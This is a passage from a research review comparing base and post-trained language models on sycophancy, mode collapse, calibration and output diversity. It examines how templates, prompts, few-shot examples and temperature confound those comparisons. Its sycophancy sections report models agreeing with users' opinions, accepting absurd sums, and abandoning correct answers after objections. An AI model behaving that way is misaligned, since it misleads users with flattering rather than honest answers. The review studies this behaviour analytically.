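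One suspicion was that the model with "zero RLHF steps" was not a base model. Anthropic had described a training process in which RLHF started from a model that had already gone through context distillation. This is a form of fine-tuning that makes a model behave as though every prompt began with a set of example conversations. Anthropic used fourteen, in which an assistant is always polite and helpful. If Perez and colleagues had started from such a model, their "before" model would already have been tuned, and its sycophancy would have been unsurprising. Nostalgebraist had already asked Perez about this, and Perez answered that the paper did not use context distillation at any point.

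Perez conceded that the team had tried only one bare prompt and that others might give different results. Perez added that it would have been more precise to attribute the behavior to the pretrained model together with the Human/Assistant prompt. That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, since nostalgebraist used nearly the same prompt. That leaves some difference in pretraining as the explanation. Outsiders could not run Anthropic's models or inspect either company's data, so nobody has established what the difference was.

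### The same test on PaLM

Google's larger base models agree with the user's opinion more often than its smaller ones, as Anthropic's do. Wei and colleagues tested the PaLM base models and Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned versions of them, on three sets of opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, in the same Human/Assistant format. Agreement increased by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter base model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. When the user's opinion was deleted from the prompt, the models had no preference for the same answers, so they were responding to the opinion.

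Instruction tuning had a large effect on sycophancy, unlike RLHF in Anthropic's test. Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's view 26.0% more often than PaLM-8B. The tuning was supervised fine-tuning, so raters rewarding flattery, the usual explanation for sycophancy, can't be the cause. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model never learned from its training data to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

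Another possible explanation is that tuning mainly made the model better at following the question. To agree with a user, a model has to work out which lettered option matches the biography. Wei and colleagues mention this as a reason larger models might score higher, and it could also inflate the effect of tuning on a small model. This explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's davinci, which stayed near one half with 175 billion parameters, well above the size at which PaLM had begun to agree.

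Wei and colleagues then showed that more SFT could have the opposite effect. They trained Flan-PaLM for another 1,000 steps on examples in which a user voiced an opinion that had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Agreement on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model.

They also tested the models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all the Flan-PaLM models rejected these when the user expressed no opinion but accepted them when the user agreed with them. After the extra training, the larger models rejected the sums even when the user agreed, but the smallest began to accept every one. The test included no correct sums, so a model that had only learned to disagree would also have passed. It also covered only tuned models, so it can't show how base and tuned models differ. Still, on opinion questions, SFT on one dataset raised sycophancy and SFT on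 another lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim about how SFT affects sycophancy.

None of the three companies' results shows that RLHF causes sycophancy. RLHF made little difference in Anthropic's models, an OpenAI model without RLHF was just as sycophantic as those with it, and Google's models were not trained with RLHF. There are still reasons to expect an effect. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that people judging pairs of responses were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. But that study's main finding, consistent sycophancy in five assistants, did not come from a comparison with base models. Later measurements at each stage of training may explain much of the disagreement.

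### Mode collapse and a training method OpenAI had not used

The other history begins in 2022, when Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same response each time it was given the same prompt, even at temperature 1. "Mode collapse" is an older term for what happens when a generative model's output shrinks to a few types. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it assigned many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. The older davinci gave varied replies.

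When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. The probability of text-davinci-002's most likely number ranged from about 10% to about 70% across prompts. When Janus presented the task as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a more even spread than davinci.

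Janus also edited responses partway through and let text-davinci-002 continue. The continuation usually fit the edit for about a sentence, then often returned to the original ending, sometimes word for word. Janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperature. Raising text-davinci-002's temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. This suggested that tuning had done more than sharpen the probabilities.

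Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and OpenAI's documentation later confirmed that it was a FeedME model. Janus added a correction at the top, removed RLHF from the title and admitted discussing the model's "RLHF" behavior with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. The assumption had seemed safe because everyone shared it and RLHF would explain narrow output well.

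Janus's observations stand, but they concern a different method. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated responses used for FeedME came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. OpenAI has not said which models these were, but if some had undergone RLHF, training on their responses might have given text-davinci-002 the behavior Janus observed.

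### A replication with the wrong base model

In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture tested the claim on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI really had trained with RLHF. They measured the entropy of the next token, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that gives each of the 101 numbers the same probability has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If it instead gives the number 97 a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers, the entropy is 2.9 bits.

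Text-davinci-003 did not share the fixation on 97. On another prompt, the supposed base model, davinci, had by far the lowest entropy of the three, the reverse of what Janus had described. Commenters then pointed out that davinci was not the base. OpenAI had made both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002. (The davinci-002 in nostalgebraist's rerun is a different, later base model.) Janus had also compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, while suspecting in a footnote that code-davinci-002 was the real base and noting that it and davinci usually produced similar random numbers.

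When the researchers reran the prompts with code-davinci-002, the base model no longer had by far the lowest entropy, which had been the most striking part of their result. They found a new prompt on which the base model's entropy was lowest, but called this weaker than they had hoped because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number. Two other findings held. Text-davinci-003 still didn't collapse onto 97, and across four prompts neither the base model nor the tuned ones consistently had the highest entropy. However, two of those four prompts imitated computer sessions, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave varied answers to prompts of that kind.

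Another part of the replication still relies on davinci. Janus had repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 to continue a joke story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, and in the continuations the lawyer kept walking out. The Conjecture researchers got the same ending from davinci in six of ten attempts. They sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied, and three of the other attempts got stuck in repetition. The result shows that the ending isn't unique to tuned models, but it doesn't rule out that tuning affected how often the ending appears.

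They also suggested that RLHF might narrow output less than SFT because the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far entropy can fall. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. They admitted that the limit might be too loose to matter. After they had written the post, OpenAI's GPT-4 report described an overconfident tuned model, and they accepted it as a case in which RLHF had lowered entropy.

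The most important objection, raised by a commenter, was that next-token entropy can miss a lack of diversity in longer texts. It captures everything relevant when the answer is a single number, but stories can vary at every word and still always reach the same outcome. Janus had passed on an example from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time. After too much training against a reward for positive sentiment, every story a model wrote ended up at a wedding party, though its next-token entropy along the way might have looked normal. The commenter added that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, the opposite of what the entropy figures suggested, and proposed comparing embeddings of whole texts, as many later studies of diversity have done. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this but gave up because OpenAI's embedding model put similar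 responses far apart.

So the replication showed that RLHF need not give a model a favorite number, which is one symptom of reduced variety. It did not show that text-davinci-003's answers were as varied as its base model's. West and Potts later studied random numbers using tuned models with a known base, and found that the tuned models gave a narrower range of answers.

### How much chat text is in a base model?

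Repeating these tests on current models would require base models that were not trained on chatbot text. Perez and colleagues' models and davinci predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so text copied from ChatGPT can't explain why their results disagreed. Later base models were trained on web data that contains a good deal of such text.

The clearest traces of chatbot writing are in scientific papers, a common source of pretraining text. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted words that chatbots overuse. Forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of open-access papers in the PMC archive in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024. In another database, the share of publications containing "delve" rose from 0.46% to 4.3%. Some researchers may have picked up the words from other people, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large rise in two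 years. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how the company built a pretraining dataset from public web crawls, also reports a steep rise in a proxy for machine-written text in recent crawls.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) relies mainly on davinci-002 as its base model because the paper considers it relatively "clean", whereas it couldn't rule out that Llama and Mistral had trained on other models' output.

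Developers also add assistant-style data on purpose, usually in midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining data of OLMo 2, an open model. Flan is a collection of instruction tasks from the same family that Google used to turn PaLM into Flan-PaLM. So later developers make base models with data closely related to the post-training data that raised sycophancy in 2023.

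For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give a full breakdown of the 100 billion midtraining tokens:

| Assistant-style data in Olmo 3's midtraining | Tokens (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| Tülu 3 SFT data | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Written-out reasoning, nine sources | 8.3 | 8.3% |

The Tülu 3 portion contains 1.45 million documents, more than the roughly one million examples in Tülu 3's own SFT. By number of examples, the base model has had the equivalent of a full SFT run before post-training begins. The conversations have no chat template, only blank lines between messages.

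With the instruction and reasoning data included, an intermediate version of the base model scored higher on every group of benchmarks, not only math, and the average rose from 48.8 to 50.7. Ettinger and colleagues tested ability but not calibration, sycophancy or diversity, so the effect of this data on those properties in Olmo 3 remains unmeasured.

The practice is spreading. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model whose developers reused Olmo 3's midtraining mix. *MidTool* (2026) provides 20.3 billion tokens of midtraining data for tool use, with the interactions written as plain-text chats.

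When developers don't publish their training data, a model's behavior can reveal what the data contained. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 math questions to several base models with no template or instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues called it "a nearly pure base model".

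Liu and colleagues also compared giving the model only the question with the traditional way of prompting a base model, which is to show it four solved examples first. Across five math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8 with the examples and 38.2 without them. A model that had only learned to continue documents should benefit from examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers, and note that Qwen's developers used data from a chat model in pretraining. Liu and colleagues therefore describe these base models as already "SFT-like". Lambert considers uncertainty about the training data of Qwen's base models a substantial confounder in early RLVR research.

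Base models can refuse harmful requests, so not all of a chat model's refusals can be attributed to tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Assuming that base models never refuse would therefore have overstated the effect of tuning by a factor of about two.

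Leaked ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data can't be the only reason that base models refuse requests. One of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web text collected before ChatGPT existed, and it also refused about half the requests. Chat text may well have shaped how the newer base models refuse, though. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt where its chat version moralized at length. This contrast is suggestive at best, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and quality.

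Recent base models do not behave just like assistants. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given a chat template, and it also differed from its tuned version when given a plain prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* found the word "philosophy" in fewer than 9% of the base model's responses to introspective questions, compared with 34% of the tuned model's. The two models were also given different prompts, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

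Chat data in pretraining can make the measured effect of post-training too small. Suppose that RLHF made an early chatbot sycophantic, that its conversations spread across the web, and that a new base model learned from them how assistants talk. The new model would be sycophantic when prompted as an assistant, even before any tuning. Further RLHF might then add nothing, and a comparison of the base and tuned models would show no effect, even though RLHF originally caused the sycophancy. No one has traced this whole chain in a real model, but each step is plausible. A small difference between base and tuned models is therefore weaker evidence that post-training has little effect in a 2026 model than in a 2022 one.

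Developers also differ in which checkpoint they release as the base model. Olmo 3's midtraining comes before that checkpoint, while SmolLM3's comes after it. Yang and colleagues could therefore see agreement jump during SmolLM3's midtraining, but a similar jump in Olmo 3 would already be included in the base model's score. If a model's intermediate checkpoints are published, researchers can avoid this problem by also testing the last checkpoint before midtraining. For most other models, they can only report which "base" they used and what its developers have disclosed about its data.

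## The same model under different prompts and chat templates

When a base model and its tuned version each run in their native format, both the weights and the prompt differ. Running one set of weights under several prompts shows how much the prompt alone affects the results, and whether a reported difference would hold under another reasonable prompt.

### Overconfidence with and without the template

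Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for calibration with six pairs of models from three developers. Each pair answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU in three conditions: the base model with a plain-text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The base model and the tuned model in plain text differ only in their weights. The two runs of the tuned model have the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the prompt. The figures are percentage points of expected calibration error (ECE), computed from the probabilities of the four answer letters:

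| | ECE of the base model | Added by tuning | Added by the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Average | 6.2 | 13.1 | 2.7 |

Tuning worsened calibration in every pair even without the template, so the format can't explain the whole effect. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the tuned models' overconfidence. On average, tuning worsened calibration almost five times as much as the template did, but Gemma 3 4B accounts for much of that difference. In the two Llama pairs, the template contributed about half of the total increase in calibration error.

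The share attributed to the template also includes a change of wording, because the plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" while the templated one tells the model to answer the question. The study did not run the base models with the template, whereas Shapira and colleagues included such a run in their study of games. If the template causes overconfidence only in a model trained on it, the effect depends on both the template and the training, but this design attributes all of it to the template.

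Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then prompted the models directly for their confidence, using three methods. With P(True), they asked whether a given answer was correct and took the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. With the other two, they asked for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They did this for each of the four options of every question. Tuning without the template worsened calibration in all 18 combinations of model and method. Adding the template worsened it further in 12 and improved it in six. With P(True), the template lowered the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.0 to 23.3 points and also lowered the error of both Qwen3 models. With percentages, it lowered the error of Llama 3.1 8B by 14 points but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B by 20.

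These results seem to contradict Proskurina and colleagues, who found that tuning usually improved the calibration of stated confidence. The results probably differ because they asked each model only about the answer it had selected. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer it is shown. If it judges only its selected answers, and 70% of them are right, its calibration error is 20 points. If it judges all four options, one of which is right, its error is 65 points. A tuned model that states high confidence in every answer can therefore score better than its base on the first test and much worse on the second.

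### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Average confidence was higher by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The model would not have chosen most of these answers itself, since the researchers inserted all four options and it would have chosen at most one. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed the same tendency, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

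Averaged over the six models, the ECE in percentage points was:

| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template, answer as the assistant's | Tuned, template, answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 39.3 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Phrase | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

So the template raises the error when the answer is in the assistant's message and lowers it when the answer is in the user's message. With phrases, the comparison between base and tuned models reverses, and the tuned models are 10 points better than their bases.

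Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting answers as the user's to get more trustworthy confidence estimates. This reduces the error in the models' confidence, but perhaps without improving their judgment. Three quarters of the options were wrong and the models were overconfident about most of them, so anything that lowers confidence in all the options will improve the score. The researchers generally saw no clear difference in how confidence shifted for right and wrong answers. They also changed the question slightly, from whether "your answer" is correct to whether "the answer" is.

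### Rewording the question

Even without a template, a tuned model may be more sensitive than its base model to how a question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, and its chat version. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and collected 12 answers to each question, either all to one wording or divided among two to six paraphrases. They measured the model's uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning.

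Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a right one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The paper calls this calibration, but AUROC and ECE measure different things. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high on every question can still have a perfect AUROC.

| AUROC (%) | Base | Chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 87.5 | 79.2 | 8.3 |
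| TriviaQA, six wordings | 88.1 | 83.6 | 4.5 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 77.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 77.9 | 73.1 | 4.8 |

The base model gained almost nothing from averaging over six wordings of each question, while the chat model gained 4 to 5 points. A study that uses only one wording per question would therefore report about twice as large a disadvantage for the chat model.

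Cox and colleagues also computed how much of the variation in answers lay between paraphrases rather than within them. With two paraphrases, the share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions. Sampling noise alone would give 16.7%. With six paraphrases, the models differed by only about one percentage point, but each paraphrase had only two answers, so noise alone would give 50%. The chat model seems to depend modestly more on wording, but the comparison covers only one lineage of an old model.

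Rewording can also move two models in opposite directions. The sycophancy benchmark SycEval measures how often a model abandons its answer after a scripted user objection. In *Are You Sure You're Sure? Two Confounds in a Sycophancy Benchmark*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) varied the script for three tuned models. When the objection named a specific answer instead of just calling the model wrong, the share of responses that adopted the user's answer rose by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

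They also moved the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question. Qwen2.5-3B then gave up correct answers 19.0 points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. These figures come from only 36 questions, and the instruction's wording changed a little with its position, but the difference between the two models is statistically significant. Both models are tuned, but if a change to such a routine instruction can shift them in opposite directions, it could do the same to a base model and its tuned version, and a study with one fixed prompt would not detect this.

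### Templates and diversity

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions both inside the full chat template and as a bare sentence. For questions and stories, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance in meaning between them. For news, travel tips and book recommendations, they drew 1,024 responses and computed the entropy of the topics, places or titles. The bare instruction gave more varied responses in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, the average distance for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

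Tülu 3 8B after SFT scored 0.39 on the same task with its template, slightly more than Llama without one, so how a model was trained also matters. The five-model comparison shows that the template lowers a tuned model's diversity. Because it includes no base models, it doesn't show how much of the usual gap between base and tuned models the template accounts for.

To find out which part of the template reduces diversity, Yun and colleagues simplified it in steps for three models. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones, or keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored some of the diversity, and using the bare instruction restored the most. The layout of a conversation therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of particular tokens. This is a problem for studies that give both models a plain-text dialogue as a compromise, because the tuned model will probably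 still write much as it does in its template.

Changing other settings did not reliably offset the template's effect on diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity under both prompts, but considerably less with the template. Asking for creativity within the template had mixed results in a small Llama model. On the three story tasks, the request closed only 9% to 18% of the gap to the bare instruction. For travel tips, it raised the entropy from 2.10 to 3.51, above the bare instruction's 3.13. For books, the entropy fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

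### A tuned model without its template

More varied responses need not be good ones. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on Tülu 3's SFT data in a chat template and compared the result with its base model on standard tests:

| Score (%) | Base | Tuned, template | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
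| HumanEval (writing Python) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |

Without its template, the tuned model scores much closer to its base on all four tests, whether tuning had raised or lowered the score. Some of the diversity seen with the bare prompt may likewise be a return to the base model's behavior. A reward model also rated responses to 805 general instructions higher when they were written with the template.

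Another of their models was trained on the same data without any markup, so a bare instruction is its normal format. It solved 43.6% of the GSM8K problems and was more diverse than the templated model on eight of nine tasks. On two of the three story tasks, however, it was only slightly more diverse, scoring 0.40 against 0.36 and 0.39 against 0.38. The model trained with a template had reached 0.47 and 0.46 on those tasks when given a bare prompt. Part of that diversity probably came from running the model in a format it had not been tuned on.

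On other tasks, removing the template can lower or raise performance. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the validity score of Llama 3.1 8B's screening decisions was 0.622 with a raw prompt and 0.781 with the template, and the template raised the scores of two smaller models even more. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered the accuracy of all six models on 200 math questions when the prompt included one solved example.

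Removing the template can reverse a comparison with the base model. *As a Language Model* used the same three conditions as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues on eight pairs of base and tuned models, with prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of the base models' responses, 36% of the tuned models' responses in plain text and 53% with the template, so training and the template both increased them. Statements such as "I feel" appeared in 5.5%, 15% and 1% of responses in the same three conditions. Tuning therefore appears to nearly triple these statements when both models get plain text, but to almost eliminate them when each model gets its usual format.

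### Does a base model's first token count as an answer?

A base model's output is not necessarily an attempt to answer the question, even when the prompt is plain text, which may suit the model better. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas make this objection in a position paper, *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025). Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations, whether or not they are correct. Even good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose, for example to explain a common mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in the pretraining data of OLMo 2.

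Given a question followed by "Answer:", a base model might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong. An evaluation program that scores only the first token would record an error, even though the full text might be accurate. In post-training data, the text after the assistant marker is meant to be a successful response, so it is fairer to treat a tuned model's first letter as its answer. On this view, a difference in accuracy between the two models combines a change in ability with a change in whether the text is an attempt to answer the question.

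Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on two kinds of logic prompt, with 7,600 prompts of each kind. Both kinds begin with a sentence such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner." The first kind adds that Ann had lunch, so it follows that Sam made dinner. The second adds that Sam made dinner, but it does not follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds with whichever half of the first sentence the prompt had not repeated.

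This shows that a valid conclusion from a base model can be a by-product of copying. It is weaker support for the claim that base models are not trying to answer, because a model that tried to answer but was bad at logic would make the same mistakes. The test included no tuned models, so it can't show that tuning removes the pattern.

Evaluations seem to misread base models more often with some prompt layouts than with others. The base version of GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated on OpenAI's multiple-choice test. If it had often given a wrong letter that it would have gone on to correct, its probability for the right letter would have been noticeably too low. This kind of misreading was probably rare in a standard quiz layout, at least for that model.

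Other layouts are much less safe. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening of a data field named "decision", which left room only for a word such as "accept" or "reject". Base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted words. With less structured endings, that share fell below 10%. They tried 14 variants of the prompt and had to drop four because too few base models gave usable probabilities. In the other ten, base models predicted human choices better than tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the result holds when the prompt is reworded, but only for prompts that get a usable answer from a base model.

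### Solved examples in the prompt

The usual way to get answers from a base model is few-shot prompting, which puts several solved questions before the new one, whereas a zero-shot prompt contains only the question. After five questions followed by correct answers, another correct answer is the natural continuation. Chan and colleagues agree that examples could in principle solve the problem they describe, but note that a model may simply copy the examples' format or the frequency of each answer. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that a biased selection of examples worsens calibration.

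Examples can also change how a model arrives at its answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave GSM8K problems to 29 open-weight models, with and without five examples that showed only the final answers. In one condition, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points in the first condition and raised it by 2.87 in the second.

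The models had not kept to the request. Without examples, they wrote long answers to 43.7% of the problems, and most of those answers contained reasoning. With examples, the share of long answers fell to 4.0%. The examples helped a little when the models had to answer at once, but otherwise they did more harm than good by discouraging the models from working the problems out.

If a study gives the base model examples and the tuned model none, the tuned model may reason in writing while the base model follows its examples and answers directly. Part of the gain attributed to training then comes from the written reasoning. The confidence scores may not be comparable either, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning changes calibration in base models as well.

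Ariel and colleagues' second condition is one way to avoid this problem. Average accuracy in that condition stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request, but when the models were free to continue, accuracy varied with how much they wrote. Writing the opening of the answer also gives a base model something definite to complete, much as Shapira and colleagues' data field did. However, it means testing a tuned model under a restriction that its users don't impose.

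A model does not always need examples to respond in the required form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small tuned model, on classifying online comments. With no examples and no system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's message), almost none of its responses had the required form. Adding examples fixed many of them, but adding a system prompt instead fixed nearly all, with no need to choose and order examples.

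Examples do not always help a base model. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14 points higher without them. A tuned version that scored between those two results would look better than the base model prompted with examples but worse than the base model prompted without them. A fair way to compare accuracy is to try the same set of prompts on both models, choose each model's best prompt on one set of questions, and compare their scores on another. Diversity and agreement with the user have no best value to select for, so a study can only report how the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

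## Temperature and other decoding choices

Tuned models tend to be overconfident and repetitive, as is any model sampled at a low temperature, so post-training may merely lower a model's effective temperature. If so, raising the temperature would undo it, and much of the evidence that tuning harms calibration and diversity would reflect a decoder setting. This is exactly true in one idealized case, and the mathematics of that case also shows where the idea fails.

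### When a higher temperature restores the base model

Take reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, let *p(y)* be the base model's probability of response *y*, *r(y)* the reward for that response and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

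The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives *r(y)* = β ln(*p\*(y)*/*p(y)*) + β ln *Z*. With that in place of *r(y)*, the objective becomes β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖*p\**). Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals *p\**. The ideal tuned model is therefore the base model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled.

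Now suppose that the reward is *c* times the logarithm of the base probability, so that responses earn more the likelier the base model was to write them. The multiplier is then *p(y)* to the power *c*/β, and

$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1+c/\beta}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales. At *T* = 1 + *c*/β, this cancels the power applied by tuning and recovers the base model exactly. For example, if three answers have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and *c*/β is 1.5, tuning raises them to the power 2.5, which gives about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01 after rescaling. Sampling the tuned model at temperature 2.5 restores the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

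A temperature *T* can restore the base model only if ln *p* + *r*/β equals *T* ln *p* plus a constant, so the reward *r* must be a multiple of ln *p* plus a constant. There is some reason to expect rewards of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to typicality bias, a tendency of human annotators to prefer familiar text, which is roughly the text to which a base model assigns high probability. But annotators also reward accuracy, politeness and much else, and temperature can't undo the effect of those rewards.

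Suppose that raters like the second of the three answers and that exp(*r*/β) is 4 for it and 1 for the others. The tuned probabilities are then 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. Temperature never changes which of two answers is more probable, so the second answer remains the most probable however high the temperature.

Real rewards probably mix the two kinds. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) writes the resulting distribution as the base distribution raised to a power and multiplied by exp(*r*/β) for the task reward. Raising the temperature by the right amount cancels the power but only weakens the other factor, leaving exp(*r*/(β*T*)). The power may also differ from prompt to prompt, in which case no single temperature cancels it for all of them.

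When a program only marks answers right or wrong, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same and there is no sharpening among them to undo. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may still collapse onto a few right answers when the penalty is weak, because it may be unable to represent the ideal solution and can earn nearly the full reward by always writing the same right answer. This prediction is qualitative. The surviving answer need not be the base model's most probable one, so the result could look very different from a base model at low temperature.

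### Why long texts are different

The derivation treats a whole response as one choice, but a decoder applies temperature to one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent. The difference lies in the rescaling. If α is the power, sharpening whole responses divides every *p(y)*^α by the same constant. Sharpening token by token also rescales at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far:

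$$\text{whole response: } \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z} \qquad\qquad \text{token by token: } \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}$$

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that these agree only if the product is the same for every response, which it generally isn't.

Changing the temperature token by token can fail to restore a base model's distribution, as a small example shows. Suppose that a base model starts its reply with one of two words. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same stock reply. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six different replies, each with an overall probability of 0.1. Tuning that squares the probability of every reply and renormalizes raises the stock reply's probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 0.73. Sampling the tuned model at temperature 2 would reverse this if the temperature applied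 to whole replies, but it applies to each token, so the stock reply's probability falls only to 0.62. No temperature returns it to 0.4, because the first word is now more probable than the second and changing the temperature can't reverse their order.

Sharpening whole responses generally favors openings that lead to a few very likely continuations, while lowering the temperature at each token ignores what comes later. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two coincide only at the final token. If a tuned model's stories remain less varied than the base model's even at a high temperature, tuning did something other than lower the temperature at each token, but it may still have only sharpened whole responses.

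A cleaner test would sharpen the base model's distribution over whole responses and compare the result with the tuned model. Several methods, including Karan and Du's and *Power-SMC* (2026), try to sample from such a distribution, mainly to improve base models' reasoning. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), existing methods search for likely text rather than really sampling from this distribution, and their output barely depends on the chosen power. For long responses, it therefore remains hard to test whether tuning only sharpens the base model's distribution.

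### Calibration: one temperature often works, on the right questions

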